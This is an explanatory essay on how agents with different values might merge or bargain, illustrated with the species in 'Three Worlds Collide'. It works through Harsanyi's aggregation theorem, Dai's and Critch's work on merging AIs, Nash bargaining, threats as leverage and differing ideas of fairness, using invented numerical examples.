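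In a moral trade at the nova, humans might give every child complete pain relief in exchange for Superhappy technology. Parents could still believe that pain has a place in life. Humans would have some bargaining power, since the Superhappies "greatly desire" sex with them. But Dai's general objection to trade applies here, because somebody would have to keep checking that parents who disapproved of the rule obeyed it. A merge would avoid this, because humans would no longer want their children to feel pain.

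Caspar Oesterheld argues that civilisations too far apart to communicate should all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, because individual swaps would not capture the full gains from trade. The aim resembles Dai's, but a party can adopt this as a policy without changing what it wants. Everyone could then serve a shared goal while keeping their original desires, which is a middle course between ordinary trade and the Superhappies' plan. It would require a great deal of trust, because each party would always have a motive to go back to pursuing its own goal.

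How much anyone gains from compromise depends on what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a large group with common-sense values and a small group of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible across the universe. The large group could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians all the other galaxies within reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted, because the large group has little use for more than one galaxy. Similar compromises are possible when groups have different preferences about location, timing or risk.

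Compromise can also work when both sides want the same resources, if they can find a "hybrid good" that satisfies both. Someone who values only bliss and someone who values mainly wisdom could build a society whose members have plenty of each. If splitting the resources gave each side 50 per cent of what it wanted, the shared society might give each side 90 per cent. The Superhappies' plan for the Babyeaters' hunt would create something like a hybrid good, provided the hunters accept victims who aren't sentient.

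Merging is much less promising when both sides have values that are linear in resources, meaning that twice the matter is always worth twice as much to them. Each side will usually want its matter arranged in one very particular way, so a hybrid will seldom be much better for either than keeping its own share. Similar values don't guarantee a good bargain. Two people who both value worship but serve different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

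An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks are a hard case for merging. Merging lets them avoid a war and use their materials well, but it can't give either of them anything close to the whole universe. The Superhappies and humans may have more to gain. A pleasure that is also complex could satisfy both, and the Lady 3rd offers to learn to want such pleasures. A compromise on pain is less promising, because humans want to keep some of it and the Superhappies want none.

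### Threats

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. In another of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. She threatens to mistreat many of them unless he hands over resources. If he gives in, he loses the resources, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there. An honest trade, by contrast, leaves both of them better off.

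The damage from threats is greatest for anyone who thinks that bad things weigh much more heavily than good ones. If even a small fraction of the future's resources goes into carrying out threats, they may consider most of the future's value lost. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the right moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose their resources to extortion even if nobody carried a threat out. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats. If threats can be stopped, they expect compromise to bring about a mostly great future unless the correct moral view is linear.

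The Superhappies' concern for others makes them an obvious target for threats. One of the novella's early readers proposed that the Confessor stun Akon and threaten to detonate the local star unless the Superhappies left humanity as it was. The explosion would cut them off from the Babyeaters, whose children they wanted to reach. Another reader remarked that in such a game of chicken the Confessor should perhaps stun himself too, to commit the ship to carrying out the threat.

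The plan might have won humanity better terms than Akon got. But it would have worked only if the Superhappies believed that the crew would abandon the Babyeater children, whom most of the crew also wanted to save. If the Superhappies did not give way, the humans would have to back down or cause what both sides regarded as a catastrophe. The Superhappies could not fully protect themselves from such blackmail by editing their empathy, because they would still have the urge to relieve pain.

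A merger would end threats between the parties, since a single agent has no rival inside it to extort. The danger comes earlier, while they are negotiating how much weight each side's values will get. If each AI's share depends on its chance of winning a war, as in the 60–40 handshake, both have a reason to build weapons before they meet, and they may waste much of what they save by not fighting on these preparations.

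## How can several utility functions be made into one?

The simplest way to merge several utility functions is to give each a weight and add them up, as Dai proposed for AIs. The Lady 3rd may mean something similar when she proposes to combine the utility functions of three species. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that under a few assumptions the combined function must be a weighted sum.

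### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem is about choices between prospects. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as an even chance of a banana or a coconut. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, sets out the assumptions in a compact form:

1. Each party is rational in the sense of expected utility theory.
2. The merged agent is rational in the same sense.
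3. If every party is indifferent between two prospects, so is the merged agent.

The merged utility function is therefore a weighted sum of the parties' functions plus a constant, *U* = *c*₀ + *c*₁*u*₁ + *c*₂*u*₂ + … , where *c*₀ is the constant, *u*₁ is the first party's utility function, *c*₁ is its weight, and so on.

"Rational" here means that an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms. First, the agent can compare any two prospects. Second, its preferences are not circular. Third, if it ranks one prospect between two others, it is indifferent between the middle one and some gamble on the other two. The fourth axiom, independence, is the source of most of the later problems. It requires that if the agent prefers prospect A to prospect B, it also prefers a gamble between A and a third prospect C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds.

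The third assumption is a weak form of the Pareto principle. It permits negative weights, since an agent that tried to minimize the parties' total utility would satisfy it. Hänni shows that no negative weights are needed under a slightly stronger version, which requires the merged agent to rank one prospect at least as high as another whenever every party does.

Hänni's list of possible applications begins with "different intelligent (alien) species agreeing to pursue common goals". He warns that it is far from obvious how, or whether, the theorem applies to quite a few of these cases.

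### Why it has to be a sum

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates the result with an example about fruit. Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries. Both like bananas best and coconuts least. A merged agent that divides fruit between them has to compare two gambles on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
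| Second gamble | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut either way, so she is indifferent. Bob is indifferent for the same reason, so the merged agent must be too. If it gives two coconuts a utility of 0, its utility for the apple and strawberry together must equal its utility for the apple alone plus its utility for the strawberry alone. So its utility is the sum of a part for Ann and a part for Bob.

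Ann's part must also be in proportion to her own utility. Suppose she is indifferent between a certain apple and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a banana and a 40 per cent chance of a coconut. On a scale where a coconut is 0 and a banana is 1, her utility for an apple is 0.6. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the merged agent must share Ann's indifference, so it must value her getting an apple 0.6 times as much as her getting a banana. Her weight is the value the merged agent gives to her getting a banana. If Ann and Bob both have a weight of 0.5, and Bob's utility for a strawberry is 0.8, an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob score 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7.

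Ann and Bob each care only about their own fruit, whereas the three species care how the others live. Hänni's proof also covers that case. He writes each party's utility function as a row of numbers, one for each outcome. If the merged function were not a weighted sum of these rows plus a constant, it would have a leftover part that no such sum could produce. Changing the outcomes' probabilities slightly, in proportion to the leftover part, would then change the merged agent's expected utility but no party's, which contradicts the third assumption.

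People who want a merged agent to care about equality often dislike this result. A LessWrong post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, says they had "better learn to like it". (CEV is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better.) According to the post, an agent with an extra term for equality could choose something that everyone thinks is worse. One commenter replied that anyone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion should say which premise to reject. Several of the premises could be rejected, but the theorem has a more basic limitation even for someone who accepts them all.

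### What the weights decide

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. The parties' choices can't determine them either, because utility has no natural unit and one species' choices don't show how its units compare with another's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that anyone can build the weights into the scales, which turns a weighted sum into an unweighted one. The weights and scales together therefore make up the whole comparison between parties.

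The following example and its numbers are invented. Four outcomes are possible at the nova. In the narrow deal, Babyeater and human children stop suffering and nothing else changes. For humans, the gain from the rescue and the loss from changing human childhood happen to cancel out.

| | Humans | Babyeaters | Superhappies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lives | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Superhappies impose their values | 1 | 0 | 9 |
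| The offer | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Narrow deal | 6 | 5 | 6 |

With weights of 0.2 for humans, 0.2 for Babyeaters and 0.6 for Superhappies, the offer scores 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.2. The other sums work the same way.

| | Equal weights | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lives | 5.33 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Superhappies impose their values | 3.33 | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| The offer | 5.00 | 6.2 | 7.1 |
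| Narrow deal | 5.67 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

The narrow deal is best with equal weights, the offer is best with the second set, and having the Superhappies impose their values is best with the third. If humans and Babyeaters have equal weights, the result depends only on the Superhappies' weight. Below about 0.27, it is best for the three species to live apart. From there to 0.5 the narrow deal is best, from 0.5 to 0.75 the offer is best, and above 0.75 imposition is best.

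All four outcomes are Pareto optimal, which means that switching from one to another cannot help one species without hurting another. Harsanyi's assumptions therefore cannot distinguish a fair merger from a conquest. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the AI researcher Andrew Critch makes the same point about two players who share a machine. A machine that served the first player and ignored the second would be Pareto optimal, but no one would expect two nations to agree to it.

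Equal weights mean nothing until somebody has fixed the scale of each utility function, even though they sound neutral. Multiplying all the Superhappies' scores by three changes none of their choices, but equal weights then favour the offer, with a total of 31 against 29 for the narrow deal. Giving the original scores weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 has the same effect.

One common remedy is to give each party's worst option a 0 and its best a 1. The narrow deal then has the highest total, 2.20, ahead of separate lives with 2.00 and the offer with 1.83. But the result depends on which options are listed. Suppose someone adds human extinction, which humans score at −94 and the other two species score in the middle of their ranges. On the human scale, this narrows the gap between the offer and the narrow deal to 0.98 against 1.00. Although nobody has changed their mind about either deal, the offer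 now wins by 2.21 to 2.20.

The Superhappies may look like a utility monster, a creature that gets so much more utility than others from the same resources that maximizing total utility would give it everything. A commenter on the LessWrong post replied that the monster's utility can be given a small weight. That works, but someone has to decide how small. In practice the parties would bargain over the weights, which would then depend partly on what each party could get without a deal.

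### When one party can rewrite another

Harsanyi's theorem applies to a fixed set of parties whose preferences stay the same, as the LessWrong post acknowledges in a note added after a commenter raised the problem. If the sum were based on whatever people wanted at the time, anyone could improve their own result by creating people who agreed with them, killing people who did not, or changing what other people wanted.

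The Superhappies have the power to change the result by altering humans before the merger. Suppose they use equal weights but first make humans score imposition at 9 instead of 1, with the other scores unchanged. The plain total for imposition rises from 10 to 18, which beats the narrow deal's 17. The merged function must therefore use the values that each species had before any alteration, as the Lady 3rd's promise of compensation does.

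A party could also change its own values before the merger. One commenter imagined a person who secretly acquired preferences designed to exploit the adding-up procedure. The people running it would find partway through their survey that they had become that person's hostages. Using everyone's original values would help only if somebody could discover what those values had been.

Hänni raises a different doubt about which preferences belong in the sum. He thinks there may be reason to accept the third assumption only when preferences concern each party's own welfare. At the nova, this restriction would exclude both the Babyeaters' wish that other species eat their young and the human wish to rescue Babyeater children, except to the extent that the children's suffering distresses humans. The children could still count if they were parties themselves, but the Lady 3rd speaks only of the utility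 functions of species, and her plan does not give the children a separate one.

### Two AIs that refuse to merge

About two months after he suggested merging by weighted average, Dai raised a problem with the idea. His *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) describes two rational AIs that would refuse to merge into a rational AI of the standard kind.

One AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they ruin each other in a war or take half the universe each.

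Suppose they build a third AI that maximises the sum of their utilities. It gets 1 for reaching either target, so it will pursue whichever is more likely to succeed. If it had a 95 per cent chance of reaching the paperclip target and a 94 per cent chance of reaching the staple target, it would make only paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this, so it will refuse to merge. Dai thinks each AI should agree only if the merger gives it close to an even chance of success.

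A coin toss would give both of them that chance. But the merged AI would never choose to toss the coin, because the toss has an expected utility of 0.945, the average of 0.94 and 0.95, while going straight for paperclips has a utility of 0.95. The independence axiom implies that no agent that maximises expected utility can prefer a gamble to every one of its possible results.

Fairness often requires this preference. Another commenter on the LessWrong post gave the example of six people who all want the last slice of a pie, which can't be cut. Rolling a die to decide who gets it seems fair, but just giving it to any particular person does not. If one of them likes pie slightly more than the rest, a merged agent that adds up their utilities with equal weights will give that person the slice every time. Harsanyi's second assumption is that the merged agent is rational in the standard sense.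 The commenter concluded that most ways of combining preferences break this assumption, and that breaking it isn't necessarily terrible.

Dai similarly argued that AIs acting for groups may need a broader idea of rationality than standard decision theory, which describes how individuals choose.

Some commenters had less sympathy for parties that refuse. One discussion was about a rule that a merged agent must leave nobody worse off than they would have been without the merger. A reader objected that the rule would protect a kidnapper who enjoys keeping a slave, since freeing the slave would make the kidnapper worse off. The Babyeaters are in the kidnapper's position in the invented example. They score 8 if everyone lives apart and at most 5 otherwise, so the rule would leave the children to be eaten. The defence of the rule was that the designers of a merger are not entirely free to choose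 whom it harms, because people who expect to lose may be able to stop it, though the Babyeaters could not stop the Superhappies.

### Drawing lots for the weights

The two AIs can avoid Dai's problem by tossing the coin before they build the merged AI. If it lands heads, they build a paperclip maximiser, and if it lands tails, a staple maximiser. The new AI then maximises expected utility in the ordinary way, and each of the original AIs had a nearly even chance of success. A commenter on the LessWrong post credits Yudkowsky with the idea of making the merged utility function depend on a coin toss. Another describes a more general procedure, in which the parties agree on how much each should expect to get, then choose the merged agent's utility function by a lottery that gives each of them that amount on average.

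The 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks in Alexander's values handshake needs something like this too. Suppose both AIs value every extra item as much as the last, and a ton of matter makes the same number of either. With weights of 0.6 for paperclips and 0.4 for thumbtacks, the merged AI does best by making only paperclips and no thumbtacks. With equal weights, it is indifferent between all divisions, so the smallest difference in the resources each item takes could decide which it makes.

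A lottery solves the problem by giving paperclips a 60 per cent chance of receiving all the weight and thumbtacks a 40 per cent chance. Each AI values its items in proportion to their number, so it values a 60 per cent chance of the whole universe as much as a guaranteed 60 per cent of the universe.

The loser of the lottery gets nothing and would rather back out, so the parties must bind themselves to the result beforehand. One commenter objected on more theoretical grounds that the parties have to work out the right mixture themselves and use the lottery only to reach it, and that the resulting AI does not represent what they jointly wanted because it serves only one of them.

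Critch instead proposes making small changes to the parties' utility functions. He pictures all the possible deals as points on a graph, with the value to each party on its own axis, so that the best deals lie along the outer edge. Where this edge is straight, a weighted sum is highest either at one end or equally along the whole stretch, but where it curves, the sum is highest at a single point. The changes are meant to make the edge curve. In an extreme case, if each AI's utility were the logarithm of its share of the universe, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would produce exactly a 60–40 split.

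Fixed weights also work well when different resources suit different goals. In the earlier example, one region was better suited to making paperclips and the other to making thumbtacks. Any weight for paperclips between one sixth and five sixths leads to the same plan, in which each region makes what it is best at making.

The parties may not need a lottery if they can find a good compromise. In the invented example, a lottery with even odds of separate lives or imposition would be worth 3.5 to humans, 4 to Babyeaters and 5.5 to Superhappies. All three species would do better with the narrow deal, which gives them 6, 5 and 6.

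### When the parties expect different things

Dai's second example shows that disagreement about what will happen, and not only about what the parties want, can prevent a merger. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. They can try to open it the next day, but each attempt costs a dollar. Both value the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ.

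If they stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its own guess, which is more than 2, so both will try. If they merge and average their beliefs, the new AI gives each guess a probability of only 45 per cent. Trying either guess is then worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than 2, so the new AI tries neither. Both AIs can predict this, so they refuse to merge.

One reply to such cases, in the comments on the LessWrong post, is that a superintelligent merged agent would forecast better than any of the parties, so it could satisfy the preferences they would have had if they had known what it knows. This may be right for a merged agent much wiser than its makers, but it won't reassure a party that has to decide now and believes its own forecast is the better one.

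Critch worked out what a Pareto-optimal deal looks like when the parties' beliefs differ. He and the computer scientist Stuart Russell give a short version in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017). Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

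If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan. No fixed pair of weights can produce it. If Alice's weight is below a third, the robot always gives Bob everything. Between a third and two thirds it always cuts the cake in half, and above two thirds it always gives Alice everything. At the two borderline weights, two divisions score equally, and Critch and Russell show that at least one person still does worse than under the plan both prefer.

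The weights therefore have to change as the robot learns. Under Critch's rule, the robot multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party assigned to what the robot has observed. If Alice and Bob start at 0.5 each and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of nine to one. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores highest. The robot must also use each party's own beliefs when it judges how well an action serves that party. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, they assign the same probability to every observation, so the ratio never changes and the result is Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

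In an invented case set at the nova, humans and Superhappies merge with weights of 0.5 each, but they disagree about whether people who cannot feel pain will still look after one another. Humans put the chance at 20 per cent, and the Superhappies put it at 90 per cent. A first colony then goes through the change.

| | Human weight | Superhappy weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 0.50 | 0.50 |
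| If the colonists look after one another | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| If they do not | 0.89 | 0.11 |

In the first case, the products are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for humans and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the Superhappies. Dividing each by their total, 0.55, gives the weights in the table. Both sides have reason to sign because each expects, by its own forecast, to end up with about 0.75 of the weight on average.

It makes sense for a merged agent to trust the better forecaster's predictions, but under Critch's rule it must also give that party more of what it wants, even on matters unrelated to the forecast. Critch acknowledges that this is counterintuitive, but the parties have to accept it or they will pass up deals that both of them prefer. He suggests that a mind that worked this way would come to favour one set of values after observing the world, and might experience the change as discovering the answer to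 a moral question. A merged civilisation at the nova could drift towards Superhappy values in the same way and believe it was making moral progress.

The Superhappies think much faster than humans and probably predict better, so humans who insisted on their own forecasts could expect to lose influence steadily. But Critch assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still keeps its own beliefs. Humans who knew how capable the Superhappies were would have good reason to adopt many of their forecasts before signing, and the weights would not change where the two sides agreed. Critch also imagines one party giving up some weight to learn what the other knows.

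He leaves other problems open, such as parties lying about their beliefs or exaggerating what they could get without a deal. The Superhappies do not lie, so the humans would be the ones suspected. Critch and Russell add that a party must still be willing to keep the agreement after losing the bet.

### Satisficing instead of maximising

In *Three Worlds Decide*, the Lady 3rd asks only that the three species "mutually satisfice". She never mentions weights or a total. In the invented example, the narrow deal and the offer both pass if every species sets its minimum at 3, only the narrow deal passes at 5, and nothing passes at 6.

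Satisficing has an advantage over adding up because it needs no common scale. Each species compares an outcome only with its own minimum, and nobody has to decide how many units of Babyeater utility equal one unit of human utility. Satisficing also protects parties with little weight. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, a plain sum leads to imposition and leaves the Babyeaters with 0. Any minimum above 0 for the Babyeaters would prevent this.

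However, satisficers can accept a deal when a better one is available. Suppose a fifth deal scored 5 for humans, 4 for Babyeaters and 6 for Superhappies. If each species required at least 3, this deal would pass, even though the narrow deal is better for two species and no worse for the third.

Insisting on a minimum for each party in every decision can also leave everyone worse off. An example from the comments on the LessWrong post, originally aimed at a rule that always favours the worst-off party, applies here too. Outcome A is worth 0 to one party and 4 to the other, B is worth 1 to both, and C is worth 4 to the first party and 0 to the second. The merged agent is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or between B and C. If it requires at least 1 for each party, it always picks B, and both parties get 1. If it adds up their utilities, it picks A in the first case and C in the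 second, so each party can expect 2 on average. The Lady 3rd partly avoids this problem by offering a package, which lets a species accept a loss on one clause for a gain on another.

The species could also combine the two methods by discarding every outcome that leaves any of them below its minimum, then choosing the remaining outcome with the highest weighted sum. With minimums of 3 and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, this excludes separate lives and imposition, and the offer scores 7.1 to the narrow deal's 5.9. The Superhappies may have reached their plan in a similar way, giving their own values most of the weight but ruling out anything they thought the other two species would find intolerable.

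## Is the offer a fair bargain or an imposed one?

Akon thinks the offer is fair. When his crew recoils from it, he points out that the Superhappies have offered humanity more than humanity was going to offer the Babyeaters. He calls them "a very fair-minded people" and has the impression that they would have proposed the same terms even if they had not been the stronger side. He thinks that if humans had been the stronger side, they might have forced their will on the Babyeaters and told the Superhappies to go away.

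Akon only meets the Superhappies when they are the stronger side, so he can't test this impression, but the offer contains some evidence for it. The Lady 3rd expects the Babyeaters to refuse, and her people can overpower them, so the Superhappies don't need their agreement. They intend to compensate the Babyeaters anyway, which they wouldn't do if they gave other species only what those species could force them to give.

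Akon also has more choice than he seems to. Shortly before he answers, the ship's engineer reports that any ship with a medium-sized stardrive can make a star explode, which human physicists had kept secret. The crew could blow up a star in the system where the three ships met. They would die, but the Superhappies would have no route to the rest of humanity. Akon decides against it because nobody could then reach the Babyeater children either. He therefore accepts the offer despite having a way to escape it, which people who sign under threat usually lack.

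However, this argument is about Akon's consent, and he tells the Lady 3rd that he can't speak for all humankind. She replies that he is not an exceptional decision-maker, so his choice is a strong sign of what the others would choose. A pollster might predict a referendum in the same way, but few people would accept the prediction in place of the vote. In the Normal Ending, a quarter of Akon's crew kill themselves once they learn what the pact requires.

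### The party that said no

After Akon says he is inclined to accept, the Lady 3rd asks whether humans are allied with the Babyeater ship, which saw the human ship first and did not fire on it. He says no without thinking. The Confessor shouts a warning, but the Superhappies have already destroyed the Babyeater ship. The Lady 3rd explains that negotiations failed "as predicted", and that her ship "owed them nothing and promised them nothing". She says the ship's destruction will make it easier to sweep through the Babyeaters' starlines, and that any delay would make their children suffer. She asks Akon whether he will warn the Babyeaters, and he says he won't.

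The Lady 3rd's reasons may justify a rescue, but they don't make the terms a bargain. The Babyeaters' answer could not change what would happen to their species, only whether the Superhappies would need force. The humans may have been in the same position. When the ship's pilot says no to the offer, the expert on aliens tells him, "I do not think they were offering us that option." Akon gave his answer before the Superhappies attacked the Babyeaters, but the Lady 3rd had already told him that her people would use force if the Babyeaters refused.

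Readers objected to this in 2009. One wanted the Superhappies to keep improving their offer, which treats an offer as fair only once the other side accepts it. Another thought the refusal showed that the proposal wasn't symmetric, because fair-minded Babyeaters would not have proposed it if they had been the stronger side. The second objection is a better test of Akon's impression, because it allows for a party that refuses a good offer in the hope of a better one.

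The Superhappies' general rule might pass this test, but their terms would not. Powerful Babyeaters could also propose to combine everyone's values and to compensate for every change. They might require humans and Superhappies to eat sentient children, offer to learn to enjoy Superhappy pleasures and human jokes in return, and think this generous. The rule leaves so much open that whoever applies it largely decides what the compromise will be.

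A third reader suspected that the Superhappies had effectively hacked Akon's mind. They used live video instead of text, and the Lady 3rd's speeches suited human emotions perfectly. Because they think so much faster than humans, Akon had to answer before he could take in what he had heard. The story gives no sign that she means to manipulate him, and children really are dying while he thinks, but even a sincere negotiator can rush someone into a bad agreement.

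### What Nash's rule says

Bargaining theory can be used to judge a deal regardless of who proposed it. The mathematician John Nash published the best-known method in 1950. For each possible deal, the gain to each party is measured against its fallback, which is what it gets if there is no deal. The method multiplies these gains together and selects the deal with the highest product. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, write the product for two parties as (*V*₁ − *d*₁) × (*V*₂ − *d*₂), where *V* is a party's value from the deal and *d* is its fallback.

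Suppose two people are dividing $10 and get nothing if they disagree. If each split is scored by multiplying the two people's gains over having no deal, an even split scores 5 × 5 = 25 and a 7–3 split scores 7 × 3 = 21, so the even split is better. If one of them would have $4 without a deal, giving that person $7 scores (7 − 4) × 3 = 9 and the even split scores (5 − 4) × 5 = 5, so the person with the better fallback gets a larger share.

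Unlike adding up utilities, Nash's rule doesn't require anyone to compare one species' units with another's. Tripling all the Superhappies' scores, including their fallback, triples every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. The rule also treats the parties alike and never picks a deal that all of them could improve on. Its ranking of two deals doesn't depend on which other deals are available. But making some of the options more valuable can leave a party worse off, which Stastny and colleagues list as a drawback.

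The narrow deal ends children's suffering and changes nothing else. In the invented scores for the nova, it gives humans 6, Babyeaters 5 and Superhappies 6, while the Superhappies' offer gives them 4, 3 and 8. The table applies Nash's rule with three different fallbacks, with scores listed in the same order.

| Fallback | Narrow deal | The offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 3 | 6 × 5 × 3 = 90 | 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 | Narrow deal |
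| 0, 0, 5 | 6 × 5 × 1 = 30 | 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 | The offer |
| 6, 8, 2 (separate lives) | Babyeaters lose 3 | Humans lose 2, Babyeaters lose 5 | No deal |

The fallbacks of 0, 0, 3 and 0, 0, 5 could both represent a war that the Superhappies win. Humans and Babyeaters end up with nothing in either war, but the Superhappies suffer more in the one that leaves them with 3. The narrow deal is best until the Superhappies' fallback reaches about 4.7, and the offer is best from there up to 8. These figures leave out lotteries, which Nash's theory allows. With a fallback of 5, a coin toss between the two deals would score 5 × 4 × 2 = 40, more than either deal alone.

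The Superhappies may be able to raise their fallback by editing their empathy, since a war would then hurt them less. If the edit raised their fallback from 3 to 5, Nash's rule would select the offer instead of the narrow deal, even though humans wanted and did the same things as before.

If the fallback is that the species live separately, neither deal is a Pareto improvement. Nor is imposing Superhappy values, because humans would lose 5 and Babyeaters 8. The Babyeaters lose something under every alternative, so no deal qualifies under Nash's rule. Whether the offer is a fair bargain therefore depends on which fallback is legitimate.

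The case for judging the offer against the outcome of a war is that war would follow if talks failed, and a strong party has little reason to accept less than it could win. But a robber who says "your money or your life" can use the same argument. Handing over the wallet leaves both people better off than a shooting would, but most people wouldn't call it a fair trade, because the robber had no right to make a shooting the alternative. If humans are entitled to be left alone, the offer leaves them 2 points worse off than that, and they are accepting it under duress.

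Separate lives are harder to defend as the fallback for the Babyeaters. This fallback treats eating children as an entitlement, so anyone who stops them owes them compensation. Someone who rejects that could choose a mixed fallback, in which others rescue the Babyeater children and leave humanity alone. Humans would then score more than 6, because they would get the rescue without any change to human childhood. Both deals would leave humans worse off than this mixed fallback.

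A Superhappy would object that human adults have no right to let their children suffer pain either. The argument then returns to whether a broken finger is the same kind of wrong as being digested alive. Bargaining theory can't answer that, because Nash's rule takes the fallback (what each side gets without a deal) as given, whether or not it is just.

### Getting paid for the power to hurt

If the fallback includes whatever the parties could do to each other, the power to do harm becomes valuable. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, from a LessWrong series, describes how threats enter several standard bargaining solutions. These solutions base what each side should get on a hypothetical contest in which each tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's. Reducing the opponent's utility by one unit is then as useful as gaining one.

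With the invented scores and a fallback of 0, 0, 4, the narrow deal beats the offer by 60 to 48. Suppose a crueller species in the Superhappies' place builds a machine that will torment humans if talks fail, which lowers the human fallback to −10. The narrow deal now scores 16 × 5 × 2 = 160 and the offer 14 × 3 × 4 = 168, so the crueller species gets the deal it prefers without ever turning the machine on.

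Humans could use threats too. One reader of the novella suggested that humans threaten to hurt themselves, since the Superhappies would share the pain. Another wanted them to park ships beside inhabited stars and rig them to blow up the stars automatically if a Superhappy vessel arrived. If humans' readiness to kill their own people lowered the Superhappies' fallback from 5 to 3, Nash's rule would give humans the narrow deal instead of the offer, and they would gain 2 points.

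In an online discussion of the danger that AIs will arm themselves before merging, one participant answered that both sides would foresee the arms race and agree on its predicted result without building anything. For example, if a paperclip-making AI had a button that could destroy half of what humans value, the merged AI would make more paperclips. Such a deal would save the resources an arms race would use, but it would still reward whichever side could do more harm.

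The ROSE value ("random-order surplus extraction"), a bargaining rule introduced on LessWrong in 2022, removes part of this reward. In the simplest case, Bob can choose among several actions and Alice can only pay him. His favourite action is worth $41 to him, but another would produce more for the two of them together. Alice pays him just enough to leave him with $41.01 if he chooses the better action, and she keeps the rest of the gain. If Bob also has a gun he doesn't want to fire, he gains nothing from it. The rule's inventor proved that it is the only rule for this case that meets five conditions, one of which is that adding such a gun doesn't change the outcome.

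When both players can act, the rule calculates the outcome if Alice moves first and extracts as much as she can in this way, then the outcome if Bob does, and averages the two. For larger groups, a similar rule averages over every possible order. An earlier version for larger groups could give a player less than it could secure alone, so that player would have refused to take part. The inventor's example was a bomb that wanted to explode and would hold off only if somebody in the house paid it a dollar.

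One commenter thought the rule treated honest sellers badly. If a baker has already made a loaf and can only sell it to Alice or throw it away, Alice owes a cent for it, even if the ingredients cost a dollar. To make a profit, the baker has to agree on a price before baking. The rule's inventor conceded that some threats still work. If Bob can make $10 from an action that costs Alice $100, she will have to pay him about $10 not to take it.

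This matters at the nova because the Superhappies want human pain to end, so they would want to change humans even if threatening to do so gave them no leverage. In the invented scores, imposing their values is worth 9 to them, more than any other outcome. If they could do it without losing anything, a rule that never gives a party less than it can secure alone would have to give them at least 9, and humans would have to compensate them for accepting anything milder. Threat-resistant bargaining protects people from harm that someone would do only for leverage, but much less from harm that a stronger party believes is a kindness.

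### When both sides think they are being fair

Humans and Superhappies may also disagree sincerely about what is fair. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky suggested how an agent could deal with such a disagreement without inviting exploitation.

Yudkowsky's example is a prisoner's dilemma played four times. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Cooperating throughout gives them 12 each, and defecting throughout gives them 8 each. Suppose the other player will cooperate only if you let them defect once. You would then get 9 and the other player 14. That is more than the 8 you would get from mutual defection, but if you are known to accept such terms, everyone will offer them to you. He thinks a rational agent should refuse.

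Suppose the other player honestly believes that 11 for you and 13 for them is fair, while you believe in 12 each. Giving in would reward people for holding self-serving ideas of fairness. Yudkowsky's solution is to accept something like 10 for you and 11 for them. You both get less than you think is fair, so they gain nothing by insisting on their standard. You also both get more than the 8 you would each get if cooperation broke down. In practice, each side could list deals that are increasingly unfair to itself and increasingly bad for the other, and the two would look for a deal on both lists.

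The 2017 post *Cooperative Oracles* formalized the idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes that don't exploit that player. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed a less wasteful version, in which each player gets what the other thinks that player deserves. In the example, you would get 11 and the other player 12. A critic answered that the other player would then lose nothing by assigning you a smaller share, so even slight malice could leave you with very little.

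Another way to apply Yudkowsky's principle is to reject unfair offers some of the time. If Bob thinks $100 should be split evenly and Alice demands $60, he can accept with a probability slightly below five sixths. Alice then expects just under $50, less than she would get by offering an even split.

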